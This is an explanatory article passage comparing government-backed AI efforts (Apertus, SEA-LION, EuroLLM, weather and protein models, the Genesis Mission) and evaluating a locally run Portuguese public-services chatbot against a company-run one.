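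| Model | Method | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 per chip-hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apertus 70B | Trained from scratch | 6 million | $12 million |
| SEA-LION v3 70B | Further training of Meta's Llama | 76,000 | $150,000 |
| SEA-LION 9B | Further training of Google's Gemma | 1,350 | $2,700 |

In December 2023, Singapore announced a S$70 million programme for SEA-LION and related models, including ones that understand speech. Data was harder to get than the team expected. Hardly anything was online about subjects such as rural farming or the lives of migrant workers, so researchers had to interview people. Copyright owners raised their prices after high-profile lawsuits against AI companies. Computer-generated text was cheaper, but people had to check it.

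The team also had to write tests for languages such as Lao and Khmer because no good ones existed. In 2025 it reported that its models did better in the region's languages than other models of similar size. This is plausible, since the companies' models had been trained on so little text in some of these languages, but a team that helps to write the test has an advantage over its competitors.

The third version of SEA-LION had up to 70 billion parameters, but the team cut the fourth to 27 billion after users in the region raised concerns about running costs. The Indonesian firms GoTo and Indosat built a model called Sahabat-AI on SEA-LION, and partners in Thailand and Indonesia have helped collect data and train local versions.

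SEA-LION is less independent than Apertus because its developers can't inspect most of the data used to train the Meta and Google models it builds on. They also depend on companies continuing to release good models. Apertus could reduce that dependence. The SEA-LION team has already adapted Apertus for several Southeast Asian languages, so Switzerland's spending on training is also helping SEA-LION.

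### EuroLLM

Universities and companies in several European countries developed EuroLLM with money from the EU's research programme and time on MareNostrum 5, a public supercomputer in Barcelona. The model covers all 24 official EU languages and 11 others, and its weights are free to download. The preview version in the table has 22 billion parameters, less than a third as many as Apertus, but it scored within eight points of Apertus on every test and did better at programming and competition maths.

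In the same tests, Google's Gemma 3 12B, a commercial model with about half as many parameters as EuroLLM, scored higher on English general knowledge (78.8% to 65.3%) and competition maths (68.4% to 38.0%). EuroLLM did slightly better on common sense across languages. A government that only wants good answers in French or German would probably do better with Gemma, which is free. It would have more reason to choose EuroLLM if it wanted to know how the developers trained the model, or if it needed one of the smaller EU languages and found in its own tests that EuroLLM handled it better.

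The EU's newer consortium, OpenEuroLLM, has a larger budget of €37.4 million, about what the four big technology firms spend on capital projects in half an hour.

### Weather forecasts and protein structures

Public agencies have done better with weather models. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), which European governments fund jointly, began running an AI forecasting model called AIFS alongside its conventional one in February 2025. A conventional model divides the atmosphere into boxes and solves physical equations to work out how each box changes. AIFS has learned from decades of records how the weather tends to change over six hours. It uses each six-hour prediction to make the next one, for up to 15 days.

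ECMWF says AIFS is up to 20% more accurate than its best physics-based model on some measures, including tropical cyclone tracks, and uses about 1,000 times less energy to make a forecast. An early version took about a week to train on 64 chips, which would cost roughly $20,000 at $2 per chip-hour. Anyone can download and run the model.

Companies developed AI weather models first, and Huawei, Nvidia and Google DeepMind had all published theirs by the end of 2023. All three trained their models on ECMWF's archive, which reconstructs past global weather by combining observations with a physics-based model. In December 2024 Google DeepMind reported that a newer model, GenCast, beat ECMWF's leading conventional forecast on 97% of the measures it tested.

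In December 2025 the US weather agency, NOAA, introduced a forecasting system based on Google DeepMind's GraphCast, which it trained further on its own data. The system needs 0.3% of the computing power that the conventional version uses to produce a forecast. The first release was worse at predicting how strong tropical cyclones would be, so NOAA still needs its older models.

Training is now so cheap that it matters little who does it. Public money matters more for satellites, weather stations and the archive, which no company could easily replace. AIFS also needs a conventional system to estimate the weather at the start of each forecast. If a government cut those budgets because AI forecasts were cheap, the AI forecasts would get worse too.

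The history of protein-structure prediction is similar, except that the best model came from a company. Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold on structures that researchers, mostly with public or charitable money, had worked out in the laboratory and shared since 1971. Replacing 100,000 of these structures would cost $10 billion, based on a common estimate of about $100,000 each. The training run took a few weeks on a modest number of chips. A regular public contest, in which teams predict structures that laboratories have solved but not yet published, let researchers compare methods fairly. AlphaFold won it decisively in 2020.

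Public researchers had the same data but did not build the model first, which suggests that a well-funded company team can be better at building it. But public research was a useful safeguard. When Google DeepMind announced AlphaFold 3 in 2024, it did not release the code and limited what people could do with the online version. Because the data was public, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology were able to release Boltz-1, an open model of similar accuracy, later that year.

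The case for public spending is therefore stronger for data and tests than for a protein model. A government could wait to see what models companies build and pay for an open copy only if the companies restrict access.

### The Genesis Mission

President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to give American scientists a single platform that connects the national laboratories' supercomputers, data and AI models. In July 2026 the administration announced more than $5 billion and 278 projects, or about $18 million per project if all the money were divided equally among them. In October AI and technology companies pledged tools and credits that they valued at $2.4 billion.

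The mission both builds models and obtains access to existing ones. Trump's order tells the Department of Energy to train models on scientific data, and the national laboratories have the computers to do it. But many scientific projects only need to run an existing model or adapt it to a particular problem. The companies are contributing access to their own products, so the government won't get a model of its own from them. Researchers who build their methods around free credits may have to pay full price when the credits run out. The number of projects is a poor measure of how much the mission builds and how much it buys, and it is too early to judge the science.

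The mission draws on agencies' existing budgets while the administration plans to reduce total federal research funding. Cuts are a particular problem for AI in science because experiments supply its data. AlphaFold would have been impossible if earlier governments had paid for computers but cut funding for the laboratories that worked out protein structures.

### How a government might choose

Lu and colleagues set out a method for governments to decide whether to buy or build a language model. They advise governments with limited money or expertise to adapt an existing model, even though several of the researchers worked on Apertus or SEA-LION. The steps below apply the method to a chatbot that answers questions about public services in Portugal.

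1. **Describe the job.** Officials decide which languages the model needs, whether it should handle speech or images, and whether it should only answer questions or also act for the user. The Portuguese chatbot needs European Portuguese and text. It doesn't need to write software or file anyone's tax return.
2. **Ask whether people will use it.** Three companies have 88% of the market for supplying language models to businesses, and the public already has ChatGPT. Lu and colleagues suggest that governments avoid uses where a few companies dominate and look for ones where people value trust and accountability. An official chatbot on the government's website fits this advice well. Translation doesn't, because a few companies dominate it, yet it is where Apertus has found some of its most satisfied users. Market share is a poor guide when the customer's main concern is confidentiality.
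3. **List the options.** A government can pay a company for each use, or rent a private copy of a model. It can buy a model and train it further, connect a bought model to its own documents, or run a joint service with a company inside the country. It can also adapt an open model or train one from scratch. Control and cost generally increase along this list.
4. **Compare the options on seven points.** These are sovereignty, security and privacy, cost, the effect on the local economy, the staff and equipment available, fit with national language and law, and how all of this may change. For the chatbot, privacy matters, and so does Portuguese law, since a model that has read mostly American text may give American answers. Both are reasons to run the model locally and connect it to official documents. Neither is a good reason to train a new one.
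5. **Plan for replacement.** Because models date quickly, the government should decide in advance what would make it reconsider, such as a large price rise or a much better open model.

The method is a good checklist, but it leaves open how much weight each point should get. A defence minister who cares most about sovereignty and a finance minister who cares most about cost could follow all five steps and reach opposite conclusions.

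New York City used Microsoft's AI services to build a chatbot for businesses, which cost over $600,000 and gave unreliable legal advice before the city shut it down. Lu and colleagues cite it as a warning about building AI, but a government that buys a model can make the same mistake if it doesn't check the answers.

### A local chatbot in Portugal

Portugal's gov.pt website has had a chatbot since January 2025. It covers more than 2,300 public services and runs on a large technology company's model. In *Sovereign AI-based Public Services are Viable and Affordable*, Branco, Gomes and colleagues (2026) describe a competitor they built, which runs on their own machines at the University of Lisbon. They worked with the agency responsible for gov.pt.

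Both systems look up relevant pages before they answer, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. The Lisbon system first finds up to ten page or section titles that seem close to the question, and its language model checks whether the question is about public services. If it is, the system finds up to three relevant pages and gives them to the model along with the question. The best version used Gervásio 70B, which the team made by training Meta's Llama 3.3 further on Portuguese text. They stored the model's parameters at lower precision so that it needed much less memory.

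The researchers wrote 146 questions and then made a wordier version of each. Most of the questions had an answer on gov.pt. A good chatbot should decline to answer the rest, such as how to claim a refund for a tarot reading. Another AI model scored each reply from 0 to 5 by how closely it matched an answer the researchers had chosen.

| System | Short questions | Wordy questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gervásio 70B with retrieval | 4.14 | 3.97 |
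| Company-run gov.pt chatbot | 4.02 | 4.01 |
| Gervásio 70B without retrieval | 3.53 | 3.55 |
| Llama 3.3 70B without retrieval | 3.29 | 3.45 |
| Gervásio 8B with retrieval | 2.84 | 2.70 |

The local system did about as well as the company's. On short questions, extra training in Portuguese added 0.24 points and retrieval added another 0.61. Using the 70-billion-parameter model instead of the 8-billion one, both with retrieval, added 1.30 points. The team could afford such a large model only because Meta had paid to train it and given it away. The result strongly supports adapting a company's open model, but it provides little evidence about whether Portugal should train its own.

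The scores are rough. Llama 3.3 70B scored the replies, and because the researchers had built Gervásio from it, it may have given higher scores to replies in a familiar style. Nobody checked the scores against human judgements, and a small difference such as 4.14 against 4.02 could be chance. The local system also gave no useful answer to 6% of the questions it should have been able to answer, because it wrongly classified them as unrelated to public services. In a separate test with 61 inappropriate questions, such as a request to diagnose depression, it declined 98% and the company's chatbot declined all.

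The title says such services are affordable, but the researchers don't give a cost. They ran the system on ten Nvidia L40 chips, which would cost about $80,000 at roughly $8,000 each, plus the server, electricity and staff. That is well within a national agency's budget, but the service was slow. With 100 people using it at once, half waited at least 23 seconds for about 75 words. With 500, half waited a minute or more. The 8-billion-parameter model took about a second with 100 users, but its answers were much worse.

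More chips would shorten the wait. Different software might too, because the team used a program better suited to small installations than to busy public services. To compare the cost with a company's price, a government would still need to know how many people use the service at its busiest.

### What public models are good enough for

A public body can already match a company at answering questions from a fixed set of official documents, because looking up the right page makes up for much of what the model doesn't know. It can also compete in translation when the documents have to stay in-house, and in languages that companies have neglected. Most of these services use an adapted company model. In weather forecasting, public agencies are close to the state of the art with models they trained or adapted themselves.

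General-purpose government-backed models are well behind companies' models in maths, programming and broad knowledge. They are probably further behind in tasks that take an AI agent many steps, where companies have improved fastest. A ministry that wants help writing software should buy a commercial service or use a company's open-weight model.

The Swiss team hopes Apertus 2.0 will narrow the gap. The model is already in training, should come out in 2027 and will focus on programming, maths and agents. It will also be the largest the team can train on its own infrastructure, according to Blick's *Apertus 2.0*, so Switzerland would need more chips to train a much larger one. Imanol Schlag, one of the project's leaders, argues that the effort is worthwhile because access to foreign models isn't guaranteed, and Apertus doesn't have to beat them to serve as a fallback.
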